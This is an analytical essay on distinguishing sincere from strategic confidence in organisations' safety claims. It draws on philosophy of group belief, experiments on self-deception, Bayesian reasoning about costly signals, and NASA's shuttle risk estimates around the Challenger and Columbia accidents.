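# Telling sincere confidence from strategic confidence in organisations' safety claims

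## What it means for an organisation to believe its own safety claim

Companies, government agencies and laboratories that work with hazardous technologies often publish statements about how large the danger is. Some give a number, and others say only that the risk is low. Outsiders can seldom check these statements because the test results and internal disagreements stay inside the organisation. To decide how far to trust a statement, they have to judge, among other things, whether the organisation believes it or chose it for its effect on readers.

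The drug company Purdue Pharma marketed its opioid painkiller with the claim that less than 1% of patients became addicted. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, treats this as a plain case of lying, since the number was false and the company knew it. A doctor could not have known this from the marketing material, because the same claim could have come from a company that had studied addiction carefully or from one that had convinced itself the number was true.

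Sincere confidence is a stated level of confidence that matches what the people responsible for the claim believe. Strategic confidence is a stated level of confidence chosen for its effect on an audience. A sincere claim can still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on whether the claim matches the actual risk. For example, an engineer might botch a calculation and honestly report the result. An insincere claim can also be accurate, as when a manager privately fears a failure rate of 1 in 100 but publishes 1 in 10,000, and the published rate turns out to be correct.

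Sincerity matters even if accuracy is the ultimate concern, because it takes a very long time to measure small risks. Suppose a manufacturer says that a device fails once in 10,000 uses when the true rate is once in 1,000. The probability of 100 uses without a failure is about 99% at the claimed rate and about 90% at the true rate, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two. Checking a figure like the 1 in 100,000 that NASA managers gave for the loss of a space shuttle would take far longer. Until there is enough data, the beliefs of well-informed insiders are some of the best evidence available, though insiders can all be wrong together.

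### Four states behind the same assurance

An organisation that publishes "the risk is very low" could be in any of four states.

1. **Well-founded belief.** The people responsible believe the claim and their evidence supports it. The claim may still be false, because good evidence sometimes misleads.
2. **Unfounded belief.** They believe the claim, but their evidence does not support it.
3. **Indifference.** They issue the claim because it serves a purpose, and whether it is true plays no part. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech of this kind is bullshit. As Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, summarises the distinction, a liar believes the statement false or at least fails to believe it true, while a bullshitter needs no conviction either way.
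4. **Disbelief.** They think the risk differs from what they are about to say, and say it anyway.

Belief produces sincere confidence, whether or not it is well founded, while indifference and disbelief produce strategic confidence. These states also tend to leave different evidence. Disbelief may leave a contradiction in the organisation's records, such as a memo with a worse figure than the one it claims. Indifference is more likely to leave a gap where the analysis should be. Unfounded belief can leave extensive, real analysis in which every judgement call favoured the safety claim. This is probably the hardest state to recognise from outside, because nobody involved has anything to hide.

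The boundaries are less clear than the list suggests, because many teams do not have a single estimate. If engineers think a failure rate lies somewhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000, and the press office publishes 1 in 50,000, someone inside the organisation can sincerely defend that figure. The organisation has still stated more confidence than its engineers have, because it left out the range.

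### Beliefs that form because they are useful

Unfounded beliefs can come from ordinary error or, more troublingly, from incentives. A motivated belief is one a person sincerely holds because holding it is useful, not because the evidence supports it. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, because people who believe what they say don't have to hide a lie.

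The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They had 288 participants in Munich take an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. They then told half of the participants, the contestants, that each could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. They did not tell the other half, the control group, about this opportunity. Next, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. Nobody had a reason to bluff at this stage, because an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize and the instructions stressed that no other participant would ever see their answer.

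The contestants put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the control group at 57.8%. Exactly two people in every four can be in the top two, so accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%. The control group was therefore overconfident by about 8 percentage points, and the prospect of persuading someone added another 4. This result is fragile on its own (p = 0.049), and it loses significance at the 5% level without one very pessimistic member of the control group. The gap was larger in a follow-up with 400 new participants (60.8% against 54.4%, p = 0.006). The two effects are 0.23 and 0.32 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

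The second half of the experiment tested whether the extra confidence helped contestants impress interviewers. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that gave a noisy hint about the test result. The ball had a 75% chance of being black for a contestant in the top two and a 25% chance for anyone else, so some people got a misleading hint by chance. This shifted their confidence without changing their ability. Each percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of the contestant by about 0.32 points, although contestants spoke only one sentence stating their chances. Roughly half of the effect came from the number they stated and the rest from how they came across. An outsider who judges safety claims by how convinced the presenter seems is therefore relying on a cue that self-deception strengthens.

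*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studies a setting closer to professional life than the Munich intelligence test. It reports a survey of 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments, where organisers randomly assign debaters to a side of each motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already leaned towards factual claims that suited their side and thought their side more likely to win in other rooms. The effect was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 did not detectably remove it. More experienced debaters showed less bias in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence that their side would win.

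*Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that the results held. The gap between the two sides was about 7 points out of 100 on factual beliefs and 6 on confidence. The shift in factual beliefs came almost entirely from debaters who argued for a motion (9.3 points); the shift among those who argued against one was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. If this pattern carries over to safety work, it is a concern, because the usual assignment there is to argue for the proposition that the system is safe.

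It is less clear why this happens. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, a plan for a further experiment, call the self-deception explanation popular but untested. They propose to compare people who write to persuade with people who only summarise one side's arguments. People who collect arguments for one side end up with more of them, and may forget to correct for that. The debating study found some support for this explanation. But the Munich contestants had no case to prepare when they stated their beliefs, so the prospect of persuading others seems to have some effect on its own. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, add a third route, in which participants who expected to persuade others also slanted their search for information towards flattering feedback. A company could do the same through its choice of which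 tests to run.

The shifts of 4 to 7 points in these experiments cannot by themselves explain a risk figure that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. An organisation might plausibly amplify such shifts by promoting optimists and passing an estimate through several layers of people who all have an interest in persuading others, but none of the experiments studied organisations.

### Whose belief counts

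The definition of sincere confidence refers to "the people responsible for the claim", but in practice those people often disagree, and then it is not obvious what the company believes. An engineer may put a failure rate at 1 in 200 while her manager, who saw only a summary slide, would say 1 in 5,000. The lawyer who approved the sentence "we have no evidence of elevated risk" may have no opinion about the rate.

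On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's well-known account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, by Gilbert and Pilchman, gives an example. Joe remarks that it is a lovely day, and Karen politely agrees. When Fred then complains about the weather, Karen replies that "we" think it is lovely. She seems to be right about what they think as a pair, whatever she and Joe think privately. The account fits much of corporate life, since companies have official positions and an employee who publicly contradicts one can expect a rebuke.

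Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks the joint-acceptance account fails on the cases that matter here. In *Group belief*, a post for Oxford University Press, she describes a lightly fictionalised Philip Morris. Every member of the tobacco company's board accepts the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be the opposite, and they print it in the advertisements. On the joint-acceptance account, the company now believes that smoking is safe, so its advertisements are honest. Lackey takes this as decisive against the account, because a theory of group belief should distinguish beliefs from lies.

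In her own account, a group's operative members are those with authority over the matter in question. The group believes a claim when a significant percentage of them believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not incoherent. It lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive its audience about it. A board vote to accept a claim therefore does not change whether stating it is a lie.

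Schwengerer defends the joint-acceptance view by conceding that Philip Morris does something blameworthy but denying that it lies. On his reading, the company holds a belief it should not have formed, given the evidence it had or should have had. This position is consistent, but it does not help a smoker much, because an outsider needs to detect the gap between what the directors privately think and what the company prints, whether or not that gap counts as lying. Lackey's side of the dispute is therefore more useful for judging safety claims. There may be no need to choose between the two views in general. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) that different notions of group belief suit different purposes.

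Lackey's account leaves open which members are the operative ones, but Hormio proposes an answer. She imagines a fossil fuel company whose own scientists report that climate science is sound. The directors sincerely reject the report for ideological reasons and take out an advertisement calling the science unreliable. Hormio calls the advertisement a lie. On her account, the scientists the company hired to assess the science are the operative members on whether it is reliable, and the directors have authority only over what to do about the answer. The company can honestly depart from its experts' report only if it can give a coherent reason, such as new evidence.

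This standard is practical because it depends on documents, not on knowing what directors privately think. But it doesn't distinguish directors who disbelieve their own advertisement from those who believe it. Penalties for lying may deter the first group. The second group will not think the penalties apply to them, so the remedy would be better evidence or different directors.

Sometimes nobody notices that an organisation's claim contradicts what it believes. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, describes a drug company's spokesperson who is asked at a press conference whether an opioid pill stays safe if someone crushes its coating. She guesses in good faith that it does. Most of the board knows from confidential tests that it does not, and learns of her answer only later. The company has asserted something it disbelieves, although its spokesperson was sincere. In a nastier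 version, an executive has deliberately kept her uninformed. A spokesperson's undoubted honesty is therefore weak evidence of what the organisation believes.

An organisation can also express more confidence than any of its members holds, even when all of them are honest, because it assembles numerical claims from parts. In an example from Pettigrew that transfers easily to engineering, a three-person committee must judge whether a product is free of three separate dangers, and each member counts a danger as ruled out only above 95% confidence. Each is 99% sure about two of the dangers and 93% sure about the third, but the doubtful one differs from member to member. Two of the three members therefore count each danger as ruled out, so a committee that votes danger by danger declares the product safe. Yet no member can be more than 93% sure that it is safe overall. If the committee instead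 averages its members' confidence on each danger (97%) and treats the three dangers as independent, its overall confidence is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%.

Lackey says in an interview with 3:16 AM that a group can testify to an aggregated conclusion that no member is aware of, but that a group believes something only if at least some of the relevant members believe it. On this view, an organisation can report a risk figure that a spreadsheet calculates from six teams' inputs, but it can't believe the figure until someone responsible looks at the total and asks whether they believe it.

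A workable rule is to look at two sets of people: those whose job was to estimate the risk, and those who approved the published wording. If the published confidence matches what both believe, it is sincere. If the two sets disagree, it is more informative to report who believed what than to force a verdict on the organisation as a whole. (Securities law has its own, narrower test for when a stated opinion is insincere.)

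### What words and actions reveal

Outsiders can rarely interview the people involved, so they have to rely on what the organisation says and does, which differ in how much they reveal. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker sacrifices nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A press release that describes a product as safe is close to this. A costly signal is an action that requires less sacrifice from an organisation that believes its claim than from one that does not. A lavish advertising campaign doesn't qualify, because it costs a doubting company as much as a confident one.

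A company that believes its product is safe has more reason to accept an outside safety review whose findings it cannot veto. In an invented example, the review costs $1 million in fees and staff time, and a bad finding would cost the company a further $20 million. A company that believes its product is safe might put the chance of a bad finding at 5%, for an expected total cost of $2 million. A company with serious doubts might put the chance at 50%, for an expected total of $11 million. If accepting the review earns goodwill worth $5 million, the confident company accepts and the doubting one finds an excuse to decline. If the company can veto publication, this difference largely disappears, because the doubting company can suppress the findings.

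In practice, some companies that doubt their own safety claims gamble, and some that believe theirs refuse because they want to protect trade secrets. Evidence of this sort therefore changes the probability that a claim is sincere but does not settle the question. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is sincere than if it is strategic. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of sincerity by this ratio to give the updated odds.

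The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider starts with even odds that a company's safety claim is sincere, and the company then issues a public assurance. Suppose 95% of sincere companies would do so, as would 90% of companies that doubt their own claims. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of sincerity rises from 50% to about 51%. The assurance is very weak evidence of sincerity because doubting companies issue one almost as often as sincere companies do.

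The company then accepts a review that it cannot veto. Suppose that, among companies that have issued such an assurance, 60% of the sincere ones and 20% of the doubting ones would accept. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that the company is sincere become about 3.17 to 1, and the probability rises to about 76%. If the company had refused, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.80, and the probability would have fallen to about 35%.

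On these numbers, an outsider would learn much more from the absence of the routine assurance than from its presence. Only 5% of sincere companies and 10% of doubting ones would withhold it, so its absence would lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to 33%. The starting probability also matters, since an outsider who began at 20% would reach only about 44% after both the assurance and the accepted review.

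The 76% is the probability that the company believes its claim, not that the product is safe. A company that believes its claim because it wants it to be true also expects the reviewers to find nothing, so it will accept the review as readily as a company whose belief is well founded. The acceptance is therefore evidence mainly about the company's sincerity, and the reviewers' findings are evidence about the claim's accuracy.

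Organisations can also understate safety for strategic reasons, so the same reasoning applies to their warnings. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017), an earlier version of their study, cites an experiment in which men understated their confidence to seem more likable when others could see how overconfident they were. Organisations have stronger reasons to exaggerate danger. An agency may want a larger budget, and a security firm sells protection against the threat it describes. A developer of a new technology may gain from alarm if it makes the product look powerful or leads to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A warning that would benefit the speaker equally whether or not the speaker believed it has a likelihood ratio near 1, just as a routine assurance does. A warning deserves more weight if it causes the speaker to lose sales or miss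 a launch date.

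## The space shuttle's 1 in 100,000 failure estimate

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the commission's report, he pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

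### A number for the plutonium missions

The figure comes from a safety analysis that NASA's Johnson Space Center produced in February 1985, when NASA was preparing to launch the Jupiter probe Galileo from a shuttle. Galileo drew its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, which a launch accident could have scattered, so NASA needed risk studies before it could launch the probe, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) note in their history of risk analysis at the agency. For ordinary flights, NASA mostly avoided estimating the risk of a whole mission and relied on design rules, inspection and engineering judgement.

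In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones draws on Bell and Esch's *The Space Shuttle* (1989) to retell how the agency arrived at its estimate of 1 in 100,000. A first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA, which sponsored the study, set this record aside and used its engineering judgement to substitute rates of 1 in 1,000 and even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected that the new values had "no quantitative justification at all", and put the rate at around 1 in 100 based on the boosters' track record. Johnson Space Center's own analysis put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times lower than the first study's rate.

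The passages Feynman quotes from the Johnson analysis give a philosophy instead of a calculation. NASA officials argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply to a crewed vehicle, for which "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that they appealed to NASA's history of success while refusing to estimate reliability from history. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) repeats a similar diagnosis by a retired NASA official, who said that some people at the agency had begun "to confuse desire with reality" and based their risk assessments on what they thought was acceptable.

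The Johnson analysts applied the 1 in 100,000 figure to the boosters, a manager at another NASA centre applied it to the main engines, and senior officials applied it to the whole shuttle. These claims cannot all be right. If the boosters and the engines each destroy 1 flight in 100,000, the whole shuttle must fail at least twice as often, even without counting failures of the heat shield or the fuel tank. A factor of two is small compared with a factor of a thousand, but it suggests that nobody had added up the risks from the parts.

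### What the engineers believed

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, estimated the risk from the record of earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000. The shuttle has two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each booster means about 1 in 50 per flight.

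Ullian had to decide whether to put explosive charges on the shuttle so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. In a lecture about the investigation, Feynman (1987) recalled that senior NASA officials told Ullian to leave the charges off because the shuttle was so safe, citing a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000. Ullian's own estimate was about 1 in 100, which he thought high enough to justify the charges. Managers would have argued this way whether they believed the official figure or merely found it convenient.

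Feynman then wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about the main engines. He asked the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the engines, for a couple of engineers without managers, but management attended anyway. He had each person write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The three engineers' answers all amounted to about 1 in 200. The manager, Mr. Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it and described how NASA checks reliability. When pressed on how confident he was, he said "100 percent", then "minus epsilon" (mathematicians' shorthand for a very small amount), and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

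The manager stayed in the room, but everyone wrote their answers at the same time, so nobody could adjust an answer after hearing his. The answers were not anonymous, and the engineers knew that their manager might see them, so any pressure probably pushed them towards the official view. Collecting anonymous estimates would remove that pressure if the check were repeated today. Anyone with access to the staff could have run it in a few minutes before the accident. Lovingood first gave no number, then claimed certainty, and gave the figure of 1 in 100,000 only when questioned further, which looks more like recalling an official figure than reporting his own estimate.

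In the appendix, Feynman lists four estimates for the engines:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall figure differs slightly from the 1 in 200 in his lecture. Rocketdyne's engineers, who worked for the manufacturer, were more than 30 times as optimistic as Marshall's, which doesn't fit the usual story of realistic engineers and deluded managers. The outsider gave the most pessimistic estimate. Four estimates are too few to establish a pattern, but these are roughly what one would expect if people's beliefs drift towards what suits their employer.

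Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which works out to at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. Having three engines raises a shuttle's risk, but some failures would do no wider damage. He concluded that the record did not justify claiming a risk below 1 in 500 from unknown faults alone, and known but unsolved faults added to that risk.

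### Funding or sincere belief

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the agency funded, which would make the figure strategic. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

Good evidence supports the funding explanation. The shuttle had much weaker support in Congress than the Apollo moon programme, and NASA oversold it in other ways. James Fletcher, the administrator who promoted it, at first promised sixty flights a year. Jones quotes one of Fletcher's subordinates recalling a feeling that a single wrong statement could kill the programme. But a plutonium safety analysis is an odd place to seek support from Congress, and some managers kept to the number when it no longer helped them. Even after Challenger, NASA's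 chief engineer put the risk at "10 to the minus 5", or 1 in 100,000, based on engineering judgement. A purely strategic speaker would probably have dropped the claim by then, although admitting such a large mistake would also have been painful.

NASA also acted as if the shuttle were safe. It built the vehicle without a crew escape system and put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board. Her presence is weak evidence that NASA's confidence was sincere. An agency that expected a disaster would hardly invite the public to identify with a passenger, but a manager who privately accepted the engineers' failure estimate of 1 in 100 would still have seen a 99% chance of her flight ending well, and might have flown her for the publicity.

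The lack-of-communication explanation requires that the bad news failed to reach senior officials, and they did say after the accident that they had known nothing about the seal problem. But information about it was easy to find. Staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California told Feynman about scorched O-rings before he left for Washington, and the point appears on the second line of his notes. He also found a page of NASA recommendations that called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but further down judged it safe to keep flying, so whoever approved that page had both the warning and the reassurance in front of them.

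By the time of his lecture, Feynman had a third explanation. He suggested that the people at the top knew they had somehow exaggerated and did not want to hear the details, because ignorance let them be "much more 'honest'" with Congress. He added cheerfully that many people had explained to him why this theory was wrong and that he could not remember their reasons. The theory describes a motivated belief that managers protect by avoiding anyone who might challenge it. The evidence is thin but consistent with the theory. Senior officials sometimes skipped their meetings with Ullian, and NASA discussed the seals when deciding whether to launch, but not between flights.

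NASA had already stopped work on an unwelcome risk estimate during Apollo. Jones, citing Bell and Esch, reports that a NASA analysis put the programme's chance of success at under 5 percent. The administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. His recorded objection was to the estimate's effect, whatever he thought of its accuracy, so the decision was strategic. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space, and the agency concluded that failure statistics were too pessimistic. Jones argues that the danger was real and that extraordinary care overcame it.

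On either view, a decision that began as public relations helped to produce a sincere belief. Managers who had watched Apollo succeed could honestly think that careful engineering mattered and statistics did not. By the 1980s, NASA seldom estimated the risk of a whole mission, so it rarely had an alarming estimate to suppress. Jones goes further and calls the Apollo decision the fundamental cause of the shuttle accidents. This is hard to establish, because NASA did obtain some risk studies for the plutonium missions and overrode the results.

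### Sincere error or a knowing gamble

The decision to launch Challenger raises the sincerity question again, this time about whether one component would work in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings and stop them from sealing in time. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. It was 29°F at launch. Marshall officials called the advice appalling and asked the company to reconsider. Someone told Mr. Lund, a Thiokol manager, to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". He changed his mind, and the company approved the launch over its engineers' objections.

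Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's leading expert on the seals, had shown his managers photographs of earlier gas leaks. According to GlobalSpec, he later called the company's private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum resulting from intense customer intimidation". In Jones's summary, the Rogers Commission similarly found that NASA managers under schedule pressure had deliberately gone ahead with a launch they knew to be risky and had bypassed safety procedures to do it.

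The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the decision, but she came to think that the Commission was wrong. Jones reports that the actions that looked like rule violations followed NASA's rules, and that the managers sincerely believed they did. A waiver, for example, came from a formal risk assessment, though the Commission had taken it for a decision to ignore a launch constraint. Vaughan attributes the accident to mistakes, and calls the process behind them the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from what a design should do, nothing terrible happens, and they judge the next departure against the new baseline.

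Feynman thought that officials had fooled themselves, and he documents several of the steps in that process. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When one eroded to a depth of a third of its radius, officials pointed to a test in which a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, and claimed "a safety factor of three". He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

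NASA gradually loosened its rules for certifying the main engines in much the same way. It originally required two sample engines to run without failing for twice the time being certified. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although the old rule implied a limit of less than half that. Finally, officials argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke. Each change came with an apparently logical argument, and the later changes kept the engines certified as cracks appeared.

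The shuttle's software team avoided this slide in standards. A separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would, and the team treated any error found at that stage as serious. Feynman found no sign that its standards had slipped. An outsider who can see an organisation's past acceptance criteria can look for slipping standards without knowing what anyone believed.

The dispute over the launch is about what the managers believed that night, and the evidence on this is less decisive than either side suggests. A manager who overruled a worried engineer did not necessarily share the worry. Someone who had seen O-rings erode and still hold on earlier flights might sincerely have expected them to hold again. The remark about hats is some evidence against Vaughan's account, since it invited Lund to stop answering the engineering question. The main decision-makers went on defending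 their acceptance of the O-ring risk after the accident, which supports her account, but they would also have had other reasons to defend a decision that had killed a crew.

Vaughan's finding also concerns only the managers who approved flights with eroding seals, so it is little help in judging the 1 in 100,000 figure. She held NASA's top administrators responsible for the disaster, and thought the programme could not have survived if the public had known how risky the technology was. Middle managers could therefore have been sincerely mistaken while the administrators above them expressed confidence for strategic reasons.

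The managers who reviewed the seals seem to have believed that the risk was acceptable. The 1 in 100,000 figure, however, looks like a number that nobody had properly calculated and that senior people had little wish to check, which puts it somewhere between indifference and motivated belief. The strongest evidence of disbelief is that NASA overrode the booster study, but officials may have sincerely thought that data from unmanned rockets did not apply.

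### What the flight record could show

An outsider who knew only the shuttle's flight record could not have caught the error before the accident. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The probability of such a record is 0.99999²⁴, or about 0.9998, at management's estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 0.99²⁴, or about 0.786, at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. That ratio would have reached 20 only after roughly 300 flights in a row without a loss, and the shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

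The loss on flight 25 reversed this. The probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.0079 (0.786 × 0.01) at the engineers' rate and about 0.00001 (0.9998 × 0.00001) at management's, a ratio of about 790 to 1 in the engineers' favour. Someone who was 99% sure of management's figure before the first flight, with the remaining 1% on the engineers', would have been only about 11% sure of it after the loss.

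Feynman pointed out that a vehicle with a fairly high risk of failure produces near failures as well as losses, and the shuttle had produced many eroded seals and cracked blades. An outsider with access to NASA's flight reviews could have used this evidence to doubt the official figure years earlier.

The flight record up to Challenger doesn't show that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right either, because a risk ten times higher would have been about as likely to produce it. If the true risk had been 1 in 10, the probability of 24 successes followed by a loss would have been 0.9²⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.0080, which is almost exactly what it is at 1 in 100.

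### NASA's later estimates

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk analysis, in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and combine their probabilities. *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) reports that the official risk estimate fell from 1 in 50 after the accident to 1 in 254 in the late 1990s, then rose to about 1 in 100 by July 2005, after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia.

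Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce the estimates of 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. Before Hamlin's paper appeared, Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relayed a press report that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Over the life of the programme it fell almost tenfold, largely in steps after the two accidents.

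Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analyst could have known at the time, by excluding what the two accidents later revealed. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about 1 in 10, five times the roughly 1 in 50 that a detailed analysis would have shown. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 10,000. Hidden dangers account for a factor of only 5, and the remaining factor of 2,000 is the gap between what NASA claimed and what it could have learned from a diligent analysis. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of about 10, and hidden dangers explain at least half of that error on a logarithmic scale.

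These figures come from a model built with hindsight and may be somewhat too high. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the shuttle would have had only about an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Its final record, which doesn't depend on a model, was 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about 39% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million at management's rate of 1 in 100,000.

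## Private doubts and official assurances before the loss of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam roughly the size of a large cooler broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On January 23, mission control told the crew that there was no concern about their return. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many emails, logs and transcripts from the flight, so readers can compare NASA's official assurances with what its staff wrote to each other at the time.

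### Flying again after a foam loss

The shuttle's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between missions, another case of the normalisation of deviance. In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a 12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank attaches to the crewed orbiter, and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. Photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked the tank project to find the cause, with a deadline that fell after the next flight and was later moved to after Columbia's.

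At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, the tank project's manager argued that the ramp design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that foam had never caused dangerous damage. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". But the design had changed. Even if it had not, his argument would have shown only that the risk was the same as before, without establishing how large it was.

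NASA's headquarters safety office added a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The Board calls the calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort". The office left out the earlier known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never visibly lost foam, as equally likely to fail. One loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights gives 99.2%, which is probably where the 99% came from. NASA already knew of four losses from the left-hand ramp, a rate of about 6% over the roughly 70 flights with usable photographs. The Board found two more in old pictures and, counting Columbia's, put the rate at about 10%.

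Participants in the review rejected the claim that foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue". They instead called it an "accepted risk", a term that implies foam can do harm, and approved the flight. They had reasons to avoid a long delay, which would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and put a construction deadline of February 19, 2004 at risk. NASA headquarters had given its managers a screensaver counting down to that date.

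Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, had attended the review without questioning the argument. On January 21 she looked at the slides again and emailed the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treats her email as an admission that managers had rubber-stamped the decision.

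Ham's email shows that she did not believe the argument, but she could still have thought foam harmless for other reasons. It is also unclear when she formed this opinion. At a meeting a few hours before the email, she recalled a different argument, that the foam was not dense enough to do damage, and said she hoped the rationale had been good. This suggests that she formed at least part of her opinion when she reread the slides. But the next day she wrote that she remembered the briefing and that "It was not good". If she already thought so in October, the official approval implied more confidence in the argument than at least one senior manager had.

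### An analysis outside its tested range

Photo analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit so late in the ascent. By that afternoon, before any damage analysis had started, managers had recorded a low level of concern and said the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

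One engineer on the team used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Tests of the program had covered pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team's larger estimate for the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times that size, though later analysis put it at 400 times. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

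The Crater program predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this prediction because the program had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. These were sensible reasons to discount a prediction about small debris, but nobody had tested whether they held for large pieces.

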